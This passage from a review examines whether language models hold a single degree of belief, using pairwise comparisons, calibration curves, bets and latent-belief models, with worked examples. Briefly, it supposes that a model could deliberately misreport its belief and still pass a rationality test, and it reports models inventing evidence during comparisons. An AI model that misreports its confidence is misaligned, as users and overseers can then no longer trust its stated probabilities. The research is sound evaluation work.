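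Li's published estimate, however, is 13 per cent, from a different calculation based on each poem's wins minus its losses. These totals would be evenly spaced in a ranking without errors, and Li finds the error rate that best explains their departure from even spacing. But if every pair were equally error-prone, an error rate of 13 per cent would produce contradictions on only 23 per cent of pairs, which conflicts with the first result. The two results could be consistent if errors were concentrated among closely matched poems, as a single scale with random error predicts, because such errors cause many contradictions but barely change the totals. Still, an error rate that doubles depending on the method of calculation is unreliable, and Li also found that changing the prompt shifted the estimates by more than a third on average.

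"Error" here means departure from the model's own ordering, so a low error rate does not show that the ordering is right.

### From scores to probabilities

Suppose a model picks rain in Oslo as likelier than rain in Paris 80 per cent of the time. The 80 per cent measures how reliably the model separates the two events, not the probability it gives to rain in Oslo. It might give the events probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30 and compare them with little error, or 0.9 and 0.3 and compare them with a lot. Even if it chose each event in proportion to its probability, the experimenter would learn only that the model considered rain in Oslo four times as likely as rain in Paris. The probabilities could be 0.8 and 0.2, or 0.08 and 0.02.

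Choices between events also can't determine which Bradley–Terry score corresponds to a probability of one half, because adding 5 to every score leaves the differences between scores, and therefore the predicted choices, unchanged. The experimenter has to anchor the scale with information from outside the comparisons.

One way is to include events of known chance. She might add "a fair die shows a six", "a fair coin lands heads" and "a fair die shows anything but a six", and have the model compare them with the weather events. Suppose the fit gives these scores:

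| Event | Known probability | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die shows a six | 0.17 | −1.61 | −1.2 |
| Coin lands heads | 0.50 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Die shows anything but a six | 0.83 | 1.61 | 1.4 |
| Rain in Oslo | ? | ? | 0.75 |

Rain in Oslo is halfway between the coin and the more likely die event, so its log-odds are about 0.80 and its probability is about 0.69. This works only if the model compares a die with the weather in the same way as it compares two cities. If the model favoured events with exactly known odds, the estimate for Oslo would be too low.

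The other way is to use past outcomes. The experimenter includes several hundred events that have already happened or failed to happen, and fits a curve such as

log-odds of the event happening = *a* + *b* × score

If the fit gives *a* = −0.4 and *b* = 0.8, a score of 0.75 corresponds to log-odds of 0.2 and a probability of 0.55. The past events have to be part of the same comparisons so that their scores are on the same scale, and recent enough that the model did not see their outcomes in training.

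The dice and the coin give an estimate of the model's own probability for rain, which may be badly calibrated. The curve gives the frequency with which events of that score have happened, whatever probability the model would assign them. In this example the model acts as if rain had a 69 per cent chance, while similar events happened 55 per cent of the time. A user who wants a good forecast should prefer the 55 per cent figure. But good calibration would not be evidence that the model has a single degree of belief, because such a curve can calibrate any score that tends to rise with the chance of the event.

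Researchers often use shortcuts that provide no anchor. Shrivastava and colleagues rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The most likely event would therefore get 1 even if every event on the list were nearly impossible. Wang and colleagues divide each TrueSkill score by its uncertainty and apply a softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. A total of 1 makes sense for the candidates in one election, exactly one of whom will win, but not for separate statements that could all be true. Neither shortcut distorts the studies' main results, which depend only on the order of the items.

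*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) compares rescaled Elo and TrueSkill scores with the share of programming questions that models answered correctly, and reports that weak models overestimate themselves and strong ones may underestimate themselves. Rescaling alone could produce this pattern. If a model's scores are spread evenly, their average after rescaling is about 0.5, whether the model answered 30 per cent of the questions correctly or 90 per cent. The weak model then looks overconfident and the strong one underconfident, although the comparisons contain no information about overconfidence or underconfidence.

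### What happens to a cycle

The Bradley–Terry model always produces scores, even when the choices form a cycle. Suppose a language model is asked which of two cities is more likely to have rain. After correcting for order, it picks Oslo over Paris 70 per cent of the time, Paris over Madrid 70 per cent, and Madrid over Oslo 60 per cent. Log-odds add in the Bradley–Terry model, so the first two figures imply that the language model should pick Oslo over Madrid 84 per cent of the time, but it does so 40 per cent of the time.

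A simple way to fit the scores is least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between the observed log-odds and the score differences. With scores that add up to 0, each event's score is the sum of its log-odds against the other two, divided by three:

- Oslo: (0.847 − 0.405) / 3 = 0.147
- Paris: (−0.847 + 0.847) / 3 = 0
- Madrid: (−0.847 + 0.405) / 3 = −0.147

The usual Bradley–Terry fit, which maximises the probability of the observed choices, gives almost the same scores: 0.134, 0 and −0.134. The least-squares scores reproduce the choices poorly.

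| Choice | Observed | Observed log-odds | Score difference | Left over | Frequency implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo over Paris | 70% | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.70 | 54% |
| Paris over Madrid | 70% | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.70 | 54% |
| Madrid over Oslo | 60% | 0.405 | −0.295 | 0.70 | 43% |

The fit leaves the same residual, 0.70, for every pair. This is the cyclic part of the choices, and no set of scores can reduce it, because score differences around a cycle always add up to 0, while the observed log-odds add up to 2.10, or 0.70 per pair. Measured by squared log-odds, the scores account for 8 per cent of the observed choices, and the fit discards the rest.

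The number of answers determines whether this is a problem for the single-scale view. With ten answers per pair, the total of 2.10 is 1.8 standard errors from 0, which could plausibly be due to chance. With a hundred per pair, it is 5.7 standard errors from 0, and independent random error is no longer a plausible explanation. For larger sets of events, formal tests extend this check by testing whether any set of scores, one per event, can fit the choices.

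The scores alone don't show how well they fit the model's choices. A model that chose Oslo over Paris 54 per cent of the time, Paris over Madrid 54 per cent, and Oslo over Madrid 57 per cent would get the same three scores as the model in the example, and they would fit its choices almost exactly. It would be treating the three cities as nearly tied, whereas the model in the example has clear preferences that cancel out in the fit. Anyone who reports the scores should therefore also report how far the observed percentages differ from the fitted ones.

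### Whether comparisons beat direct questions

Shrivastava and colleagues tested comparisons on five models from 2023 and 2024, using 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice datasets. Each model first answered every question. The researchers then paired each question with others chosen at random, showed the model both questions with its answers, and asked which it was more confident it had answered correctly. Each question got up to 15 comparisons.

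They compared the resulting scores with two kinds of stated confidence. In one, the model wrote a single number between 0 and 1 along with its answer. In the other, they sampled 15 answers with a number each and combined them. They tested how well each method would help a user decide which answers to discard. To do this, they ranked the answers by confidence, measured accuracy on the most confident 10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on, and averaged over all the cut-offs. The table gives the advantage of comparisons in this average accuracy, in percentage points.

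| Model | Against one stated number | Against 15 combined samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |

The second column is the fairer test because both methods use the same number of calls to the model. The gains there are small except for Llama, and they are slightly overstated because the researchers used whichever of Elo, TrueSkill and Bradley–Terry did best for each model. For Llama, comparisons helped most on technical subjects, while the combined samples did better on commonsense questions. On college chemistry, for example, comparisons raised the measure from 0.585 with a single number to about 0.75.

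When GPT-4o had to judge which question was harder without seeing its own answers, the measure fell from 87.2 to 81.9 per cent, below the 84.0 per cent for a single stated number. Asking it to reason before each comparison did not help (86.8 per cent), partly because it invented evidence for both options. Raising the number of comparisons per question from 10 to 15 increased the advantage over the combined samples from 3.2 to 4.9 points for Llama, but it stayed at 1.8 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's remaining mistakes may be mostly systematic, in which case more comparisons would not remove them.

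These results support the claim that comparisons can order a model's answers more finely than its stated numbers do. They don't show that the scores are calibrated, because the measure uses only their order. The questions were also about the model's confidence in quiz answers, not future events.

Wang and colleagues got the opposite result on a task closer to judging events. The model read a short context and a statement, and had to estimate how probable the statement was. They used only statements that the context neither implied nor ruled out, and took probabilities assigned by people as the standard. Two open reasoning models (models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer) compared pairs in both orders. If the choice changed with the order, it counted as a draw, and TrueSkill turned the results into a ranking. For one model, the rank correlation with people's probabilities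 was 0.642 from comparisons and 0.687 from direct questions. For the other it was 0.699 and 0.741. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.)

The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of comparing unrelated passages. People often find it easier to compare two things than to score one, but the models had to reason about each passage just as much either way, so comparing them added noise without saving work. The researchers suggest that comparisons might work better among passages on similar topics.

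That fits the earlier study, in which every pair came from the same dataset and the model had already answered both questions. The quality of the stated numbers may also matter. Shrivastava and colleagues used as their baseline a number that the model wrote with its answer, and such numbers tend to cluster at a few values. The reasoning models worked through each case first, and comparisons add less when the stated numbers are already fairly fine-grained. No experiment has separated these explanations, and people's judgements are a weaker standard than outcomes. Still, there is no good reason to assume that comparisons will rank cases better than stated numbers for a current model that reasons before it answers.

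### Keeping only the direction of each choice

When the experimenter can see token probabilities, each comparison shows which option the model prefers and how strongly. A model that puts 0.95 on Oslo and one that puts 0.55 on it both choose Oslo, but the first prefers it more strongly. The experimenter can fit a Bradley–Terry model to the probabilities or only to the winners. If the probabilities fit a single scale, both methods produce the same ranking, so different rankings are a sign that the probabilities don't fit one.

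*Who can we trust?* tests both versions on eight small open models that compared summaries of news articles, with human ratings as the standard. For six of the eight models, keeping only the direction gave a ranking closer to the human one, though two of the six improvements were negligible. The largest was for a DeepSeek model, whose rank correlation rose from 0.332 to 0.361. According to the paper, contradictory probabilities pull the scores in different directions, and discarding the probabilities removes some of that noise. Models with more cycles generally gained more, with one clear exception.

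Pooling all eight models reversed the result, with probabilities scoring 0.494 and direction alone 0.473. Some of the models' errors cancel out in the pool, which makes the strength of the choices more informative. The exception was a test on chat replies, where direction alone still did better at judging which reply was more engaging (0.626 against 0.619). The paper links this to a very high cycle rate of 0.44. That figure must count something besides cycles, because six replies with one winner per pair allow at most 8 cycles among the 20 sets of three, a rate of 0.40. It probably includes pairs in which the choice changed with the order of the replies.

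The paper's own method, BT-σ, gives less weight to unreliable models. Each model *k* gets a number *σ*_k, and its log-odds of choosing A over B become (*s*_A − *s*_B) / *σ*_k. For two summaries whose scores differ by 1, a model with *σ* = 0.5 should pick the better one 88 per cent of the time, and one with *σ* = 2 only 62 per cent. BT-σ estimates the *σ* values and the scores together, from the comparisons alone. Models with fewer cycles got smaller values of *σ*, and their rankings tended to be closer to people's.

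On the news summaries, the correlation rose modestly, from 0.494 to 0.505, while the best single model had reached 0.504 alone. The method is therefore mainly useful when nobody knows which model is best. It also gives more weight to consistent models, so if most models consistently choose longer summaries, the ranking will place those summaries higher too. With one model and one prompt, *σ* is redundant, because rescaling the scores has the same effect. An experimenter could treat several wordings of a question as separate judges and weight them the same way, but the paper does not test that.

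### A ranking tested against real outcomes

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), compared rankings from pairwise choices with events that had not yet happened when the models made those choices. It used 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training data ended. The models read anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out how much each project had raised. The researchers collected the predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and registered them publicly before the results were known.

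Each model saw all 435 pairs in both orders. Each time, it wrote an analysis of the two projects and then had to choose the one that would raise more money. The researchers ranked each project by its number of wins in its 58 comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model would have given the same ranking, since every pair had the same number of comparisons.

The final amounts ranged from $10 to $481,926. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual one and put 79 per cent of the pairs in the right order. The average correlation across 19 models was 0.51. Three investors with business-school training, who ranked the projects directly instead of comparing pairs, had correlations from 0.04 to 0.45. A ranking built from the choices of 346 managers, who judged only three pairs each, had a correlation of 0.19. With only 30 projects, the difference between Gemini and the best investor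 was not quite significant (p = 0.063). In a second set of 26 projects, the correlations were somewhat lower, but mostly the same models did well.

This is the best evidence here that a model's pairwise choices can contain information about the future, and that a simple count of wins can extract it. The models did not estimate the amounts directly, so the result doesn't show that comparisons work better than direct estimates. The models chose which project would raise more, not which event was more likely, and the ranking doesn't give any project's chance of reaching its funding goal. To estimate that chance, the researchers would have had to include finished campaigns too recent for the training data and fit a curve to which of them had succeeded.

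## The view that bets and decisions reveal one belief

Pairwise choices rank events by likelihood but don't determine their probabilities. Bets give more information because their payoffs are numbers, so each bet that a model accepts or refuses puts a limit on the probability. The main evidence that a model's bets, decisions and stated probabilities reflect a single degree of belief comes from the September 2026 study by Smolin and Wilder, but in other experiments, models have bet against their own stated probabilities.

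### Bracketing a probability with bets

A bet that gains *r* points if it rains and loses one point if it doesn't is worth taking, on average, only if the probability of rain is above 1/(*r* + 1).

| Gain *r* | Worth taking if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |

A model that accepts the bet at *r* = 4 and refuses it at *r* = 2 acts as if the probability of rain were between 20 and 33 per cent. Another bet at *r* = 3, where the threshold is 25 per cent, would narrow the range. A model that accepts at *r* = 2 and refuses at *r* = 9 acts as if the probability were both above 33 per cent and below 10 per cent, which is impossible. This is a mistake even for someone with no idea how likely rain is, because the bet at *r* = 9 wins more points if it rains and loses the same single point if it doesn't.

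There are 16 possible patterns of answers to these four bets, and only five are consistent with a single probability. In those five, the model either refuses every bet or accepts only the bets that offer at least a certain gain. A model that answered at random would produce one of the five 31 per cent of the time, so consistent bets on a single event are weak evidence of a single belief.

### Belief and attitude to risk

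The thresholds in the table apply if the model cares only about its average gain. Suppose instead that it gives losing a point twice as much weight as gaining one. It should then accept only when *pr* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), or *p* is above 2/(*r* + 2). The threshold rises to 33 per cent at *r* = 4 and to 50 per cent at *r* = 2. The choices that seemed to imply a probability of rain between 20 and 33 per cent now imply one between 33 and 50 per cent, and we can't tell from the choices which interpretation is right.

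Offering bets on both outcomes can help separate the model's probability of rain, *p*, from the weight it puts on losses. If the model multiplies losses by a factor *k*, it should start accepting bets on rain when the gain reaches *k*(1 − *p*)/*p*, and bets on dry weather when the gain reaches *kp*/(1 − *p*). The product of these two gains is *k*², and the second divided by the first is the square of *p*/(1 − *p*). A model that starts accepting at 3 points for rain and at 1.33 points for dry weather therefore has a *k* of 2 and a *p* of 0.4. This assumes that the model weights losses equally in both bets, and a range of probabilities could instead explain the same refusals.

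Another remedy is to offer the same prize in both options. When the model chooses between winning 10 points if it rains and winning 10 points with a known 40 per cent chance, its attitude to winning and losing points affects both options equally, so it doesn't influence the choice.

Ordinary decisions are harder to interpret because nobody specifies the payoffs. A model that diagnoses an illness may have given it a high probability, or a low probability and a large penalty for missing it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, took the model's stated probability as its belief and estimated which payoffs best explained its decisions. They gave four models medical cases in which the model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. The estimated payoffs accounted for 61 to 82 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, compared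 with only 24 to 60 per cent for the payoffs that the models reported when asked directly. Part of the better fit arose because some models deferred almost every time, which made their decisions easy to predict.

When the researchers added a probability to the prompt, the models deferred less often, as if they now assigned a larger penalty to deferring. The researchers had calculated how much each model's decisions should improve if the true probability replaced its own and the penalties it assigned stayed the same. These predictions had a slightly negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). Once the researchers allowed for the change in penalties, the correlation was 0.75. So an experimenter can't assume that a prompt about probabilities changes only the model's belief. The method also can't test whether the stated probability is the model's belief, because it assumes this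 from the start.

### One latent belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treat the stated probability as one more noisy answer. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The questions were whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a particular player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and whether the average response in a social-science experiment would be higher under one condition than under the other.

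Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. In three, it estimated how likely the event was, as a number, as one of five probability bands, or as a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In one, it made a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 used the four thresholds in the table above, each described in three ways. For the 20 per cent threshold, one prompt told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent, another described missing a case as four times as bad as a needless screening, and the third offered a bet at *r* = 4. A model that minimises its average loss should give the same answer to all three.

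The latent-belief model gives each case one unobserved number *z* between 0 and 1. The probability that the language model writes varies randomly around *z*, and this fixes the scale. For each yes-or-no decision,

log-odds of choosing "yes" = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*

Each prompt has its own values of *a* and *b*, which stay the same for every case in a domain. They determine the prompt's threshold, the value of *z* at which the language model chooses "yes" half the time. A larger *b* makes the switch from "no" to "yes" sharper. If the threshold is 0.2 and *z* is one third, the chance of "yes" is 67 per cent when *b* is 1 and 97 per cent when *b* is 5.

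The researchers require *b* to be positive, so a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this, a single number with enough decimal places could encode any set of 16 answers.

They estimated the curves on part of the data and tested them on a separate fifth of the cases. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. They measured success by concordance, the chance that the prediction correctly orders two cases on which the language model gave different answers. Guessing scores 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, while weaker ones scored much lower.

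Giving each case two latent numbers, or using more flexible curves, hardly changed the results. The researchers also fitted the curves on two of the three descriptions and predicted answers to the third, or fitted them on two domains and predicted decisions in the third. The predictions remained accurate for the strongest models but became much worse for the weaker ones.

For the best models, the single written probability accounted for more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the answers together, counting only concordance above 0.5. For example, if all the answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the written probability alone gave 0.86, the share would be 0.36/0.40, or 90 per cent. Asking these models for a probability therefore captures most of what a long series of bets would reveal.

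These results are strong evidence that a capable model orders cases the same way across prompts, but weaker evidence that it has a precise degree of belief about each case. An elderly patient with diabetes and heart disease should get higher answers than a healthy young one on every prompt, and a model with only a rough sense of risk could order many such pairs correctly.

### When the same decision has three descriptions

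The fitted thresholds are a better test of the numbers. If a model followed every instruction exactly, its threshold would be 33 per cent whenever the prompt implied 33 per cent, however the prompt described the decision. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plot, came close. The weaker models had different thresholds for equivalent descriptions, and often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet.

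The model that puts rain at 60 per cent may refuse a bet at 2 to 1 because it has a latent belief of 0.6 and a threshold for bets of 0.7. If it acts when the prompt simply tells it to act above a probability of one third, the problem lies in how it responds to bets.

But the value of 0.6 depends on using the written probability to set the scale. An observer who instead took the bet at face value would put the same model's belief below one third. When the descriptions disagree this much, the answers may support one ordering of the cases but not a specific probability for each. Smolin and Wilder take a similar view, suggesting that weaker models have degrees of belief that are not necessarily probabilities.

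### Information missing from the stated probability

Yamin and colleagues' *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests whether a model's stated probability contains everything the model uses to judge whether a patient is ill. The test assumes nothing about how the model weighs gains and losses. If the stated probability does contain everything, the model's decision should give no further information about who is ill among patients with the same stated probability.

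Suppose a model states a 30 per cent probability of illness for each of 100 patients, of whom 30 are ill. It diagnoses 40 of them as ill, and 20 of those 40 are. Among the other 60, 10 are ill. The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, yet the diagnoses separate a group with a 50 per cent rate of illness from one with a 17 per cent rate. The model used information in its diagnoses that its stated probability left out. Recalibration cannot add that information, because it would give all 100 patients the same new number.

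The researchers applied the test to four models on four diagnosis tasks, and all 16 combinations failed it, both before and after recalibration. To measure the size of the failure, they predicted illness from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by 15 per cent on average for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5 or 6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5. The reductions were largest for heart disease, at 16 per cent, and smallest for fever, at 2 per cent.

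A model can fail the test and still have a single belief. If it writes "30" for any probability between 25 and 35 per cent, its decisions can reflect finer differences than its stated numbers do. The test also assumes that the model's preferences depend only on the diagnosis and on whether the patient is ill. A model that diagnosed older patients more readily at the same probability of illness could fail because of that preference, if older patients were also ill more often.

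A model that wrote random numbers and made random decisions would pass the first test, so the researchers add a second, which requires that as the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift towards the actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met this requirement, six were consistent with a weaker version of it, and Llama 4 Scout violated it on fever. A model that passes both tests behaves like some near-rational agent that holds the stated belief, but a model that deliberately misreported its belief could also pass.

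Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's decisions contained information about the outcome beyond the latent belief they had inferred, and found little for highly capable models. This fits the idea that the stated probability is a slightly noisy version of a more informative belief. However, they inferred the latent belief from all 16 answers, including the decision being tested, which makes the test easier to pass.

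### Bets on the wrong side

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) report a sharper conflict in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They asked seven models for the probabilities of future events on Metaculus. In a separate prompt, they showed each model the market's probability, gave it an imaginary $100 to bet, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs.

Suppose the market puts rain at 40 per cent and the model puts it at 60. A dollar bet on rain pays $2.50 if it rains, so by the model's own probability it returns $1.50 on average. A dollar on dry weather pays $1.67 and returns 67 cents on average. Risk aversion could lead the model to bet less or nothing, but it can't justify a bet on dry weather. Seeing the market price might reasonably lead the model to move its estimate towards 40 per cent, but rain would still be the better bet unless the estimate moved all the way.

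No model bet on the side implied by its stated or token probability more than 79 per cent of the time in any setting. Several strong models, including the GPT models, bet on the wrong side more often than not. Most could do the task in principle, since six of the seven always chose the right side in a trial with a fair coin and a market price of 25 or 75 per cent. The models also bet consistently when the researchers changed the instruction from maximising expected money to maximising its expected logarithm, which favours smaller stakes. The directions of the bets under the two instructions had a correlation of around 90 per cent.

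Pal and colleagues consider two explanations. The models may have a stable belief that guides their bets but that the questions about probability failed to elicit. Or they may have no fixed degree of belief, as defenders of the opposing view argue. The consistency of the bets slightly favours the first explanation, but a simple habit, such as always siding with the market favourite, would also make bets consistent.

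Models can also fail to respond to the stakes. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or skip exam questions, with one point for a right answer and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong one. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 10/11, or 91 per cent. On a set of very hard questions, GPT-5 mini's average confidence was 67 per cent when the penalty was 10 or more, yet it almost never skipped a question. Only a quarter of its decisions matched its stated confidence. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

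If a model answers every question, we can't infer its belief from its choices, because it would behave the same way whether its confidence was 30 or 95 per cent. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models tend strongly to answer whatever the consequences. If so, the result shows that the models fail to act on a belief, but not whether they have one.

### Why the findings differ

The difference is partly due to the models' age. Pal and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small Llama 3.1 8B, while the most consistent models in Smolin and Wilder's study came out in 2026. But age can't explain all of it, because the models that failed to skip questions included GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are more recent than most of those Pal and colleagues tested.

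The studies also count different things as failures. By a strict standard, a model that accepts a 2-to-1 bet only when its stated probability is above 70 per cent contradicts itself whenever that probability is between 33 and 70 per cent. Smolin and Wilder's method treats the same model as perfectly predictable, because it estimates a threshold of 70 per cent for that prompt. A model can therefore show both high concordance and frequent contradictions.

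All of Smolin and Wilder's prompts told the model to reason before it answered. This alone could make its choices consistent, because the model can write down an estimate, compare it with the threshold and choose accordingly. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) compared answers with and without written reasoning in six small open models. The models read descriptions of cases from 20 datasets, such as a student at risk of dropping out, and gave a probability and a decision to act or hold back in the same reply. Without reasoning, between a quarter and half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it gave. When the prompt asked for the calculation, that share fell to between 5 and 8 per cent for three of the larger models.

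The models also stated different probabilities when they saw the penalty for each mistake than when they saw only the evidence, though the penalties carried no information about the event. When the models did not write out their reasoning, the shift beyond random variation was between 16 and 24 percentage points. This is a serious problem for using bets to measure belief, because offering a bet can change the belief the experimenter wants to measure. The study covers only small models, so the shift may be smaller in stronger ones.

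The same researchers then trained the models to keep the probability they had given before seeing the payoffs, and to choose the action that followed from it. They tested the models on new topics and on new ways of describing the payoffs. Models trained to answer without reasoning improved on all these tests, but still made errors on 16 to 43 per cent of decisions with entirely new payoff structures. Training with written calculations brought three models' error rates below 2 per cent on familiar descriptions, but on entirely new payoff structures, three of the six models did worse than they had when using reasoning before they were trained.

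Developers can therefore train a model to base its choices on a single probability estimate, at least in familiar settings. If later tests find a single belief behind the trained model's decisions, the training may have produced it, and the finding would be little evidence about whether untrained models have one.

### The belief of a model and the belief of one conversation

Another question is what the latent belief belongs to. A model's weights are fixed after training, but its answers also depend on the text of each conversation. Smolin and Wilder call the combination of weights and text an instance. Two instances can read the same patient's details, write different reasoning and arrive at different probabilities.

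Differences between sampled passages of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the written probabilities. In a second experiment, the researchers gave all 16 prompts after each passage. Answers that followed one passage usually helped to predict answers that followed another, but answers that followed the same passage were generally better predictors, sometimes much better. Instances of one model therefore share only part of their belief about a case.

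The difference affects how an experimenter should collect answers. Suppose the model's probability of rain varies between passages with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and repeated answers after the same passage vary by another 10. If she asks 25 times after one passage, the average still has a standard deviation of about 10 points, because every answer shares that passage. If she asks once after each of 25 separate passages, the standard deviation of the average falls to about 3. Only the second average estimates a belief of the model as a whole. But someone who wants to predict what the model will do next in a particular conversation should ask in that conversation.

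### Predicting the model and predicting the weather

A latent belief can predict all of a model's behaviour and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives rain in Oslo a probability of 0.8 on 50 days and 0.4 on another 50, and accepts or refuses every bet according to those probabilities. It rains on 30 of the first 50 days and 10 of the others, so the true frequencies are 0.6 and 0.2, and the ECE is 0.2. Acting consistently on this belief also loses the model points. At *r* = 2, it accepts the bet on all 50 of the 0.4 days, gains 20 points on the 10 wet ones and loses 40 on the rest, for a net loss of 20.

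Smolin and Wilder's procedure can't detect this kind of error because it fits the latent belief to the model's answers, without using the outcomes, and ties the belief's scale to the written probability. If the written probabilities are 20 points too high, the latent beliefs will be too.

Studies of real models also find that consistency and calibration do not always occur together. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between a model's calibration and the consistency of its actions averaged only 0.17. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. All were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from those they would fail.

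Relabelling 0.8 as 0.6 and 0.4 as 0.2 would repair the calibration in the Oslo example, but the new numbers would explain the model's choices less well. On a day relabelled as 0.2, the model still accepts the bet at *r* = 2, which makes sense only if its own probability is above one third.

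## The view that there is no single probability to find

An experimenter can always fit one score to each event or one latent belief to each case, even if the model has no such score or belief. Two arguments suggest that it often has neither. The philosopher Goldstein argues that, because of how language models produce text, their forecasts must be incoherent and their choices intransitive. The second argument, which is statistical, is that models contradict themselves more often than random error around a single scale would allow.

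### How coherent token probabilities can produce incoherent answers

Goldstein's argument starts from the two ways a model can turn its token probabilities into text. Greedy selection picks the most likely continuation, while sampling draws one at random according to those probabilities.

He also assumes that the token probabilities reflect meaning, so that the probability of "yes" after "Will it rain?" equals the probability of "no" after "Will it stay dry?" The contradictions therefore arise when the model turns token probabilities into answers, not in the probabilities themselves.

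Suppose a model puts 0.4 on "yes" when asked whether tomorrow's high in Oslo will be below 10 degrees, and 0.4 on "yes" when asked whether it will be at least 10 but below 15. They can't both happen, so the model must put 0.8 on "yes" when asked whether the high will be below 15. With greedy selection it answers "no", "no" and "yes", which can't all be true.

Some philosophers think a speaker may reasonably assert whatever is most likely, even if her assertions then conflict. Goldstein therefore extends the argument to stated probabilities and bets, where the conflict costs money. Suppose the model divides its weight among three coherent views of tomorrow's weather.

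| | Weight | Below 10° | 10° to 15° | Below 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| View 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| View 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Greedy answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

For "below 10", the answer "30%" has a weight of 0.4 and the other two answers have 0.3 each, so the model writes 30 per cent. It writes 40 per cent for the middle band for the same reason. For "below 15", views 2 and 3 both give "30%", which therefore has a weight of 0.6, against 0.4 for "70%". The model therefore writes 30 per cent for the whole range, although its numbers for the two parts add up to 70.

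A bookmaker can exploit this with bets that each pay $100 if they win. The model pays $30 and $40 for bets on the two narrow bands and accepts $30 for a bet on the whole range, which leaves it $40 down. It loses that $40 whatever the high is. If the high is below 15, the model wins $100 on one of its bets and pays out $100 on the one it sold, and if the high is 15 or more, no bet pays.

The same thing can happen with choices. Goldstein's example concerns preferences between actions, but it also applies to judgments about where rain is more likely. Suppose the model puts 0.4 on the order Oslo, Paris, Madrid, and 0.2 on each of three others: Paris, Madrid, Oslo; Madrid, Oslo, Paris; and Madrid, Paris, Oslo. Then Oslo beats Paris, Paris beats Madrid, and Madrid beats Oslo, each with a weight of 0.6. Greedy selection therefore always produces an intransitive cycle, although each of the four orders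 is transitive.

Not every distribution produces this incoherence. If view 1 in the table had a weight of 0.6, greedy selection would write 30, 40 and 70 per cent, which is coherent. Goldstein's general condition for this kind of incoherence is that the most likely view has less than half the weight, and the other views disagree about the parts but agree about the whole. The example also requires the same three views to produce the answers to all three questions. Goldstein writes that if "30%" has a weight of 0.4 for one band and "40%" has 0.4 for the other, "70%" must have at least 0.4 for the whole range, but that follows only if the same view supplies both numbers.

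Sampling makes the contradictions more frequent because the model can draw on a different view for each question. Goldstein claims that a sampling model can produce a cycle whenever it gives weight to two different rankings. This is slightly too strong, since two rankings that differ only in swapping adjacent items can't combine into a cycle, but most pairs of long rankings can.

### Whether the assumptions hold

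The last row of the table is a problem for the conclusion that there is no probability to find, because the weighted averages are coherent: 21 and 25 add up to 46. Goldstein says that a person unsure which view was right would answer with these averages, whereas a next-word predictor writes one view's number. But an experimenter who can see the token probabilities can calculate the averages herself, as Soru and Marshall do. If the token probabilities respect meaning in the way Goldstein assumes, his argument implies both that separately written answers may be inconsistent with each other and that a coherent set of probabilities underlies them.

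His other assumption is that the model remains uncertain about claims of likelihood and preference, so it spreads its probability over several percentages or preference orders. The argument would not apply to a model that always wrote "21%". Goldstein replies that training penalises extreme token probabilities and that human texts about likelihood vary as much as texts about anything else, so a good predictor of text should spread its probability.

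This reply is weaker for models that developers have trained further, a step Goldstein treats as irrelevant. A model trained on a proper scoring rule, as in the experiments by Turtel and colleagues, gets its best expected score by writing the weighted average every time. Current models still write different numbers when asked again, so the assumption describes them fairly well, but their architecture doesn't guarantee that it will always hold.

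A model could also avoid inconsistency by giving up the link between token probabilities and meaning. After answering "no" for both narrow bands, it could put all its probability on "no" for the whole range. Goldstein objects that this would make it worse at predicting text, because people who accept that the high will be below 10 also accept that it will be below 15. He leaves open whether any general procedure could make all of a model's answers consistent in this way.

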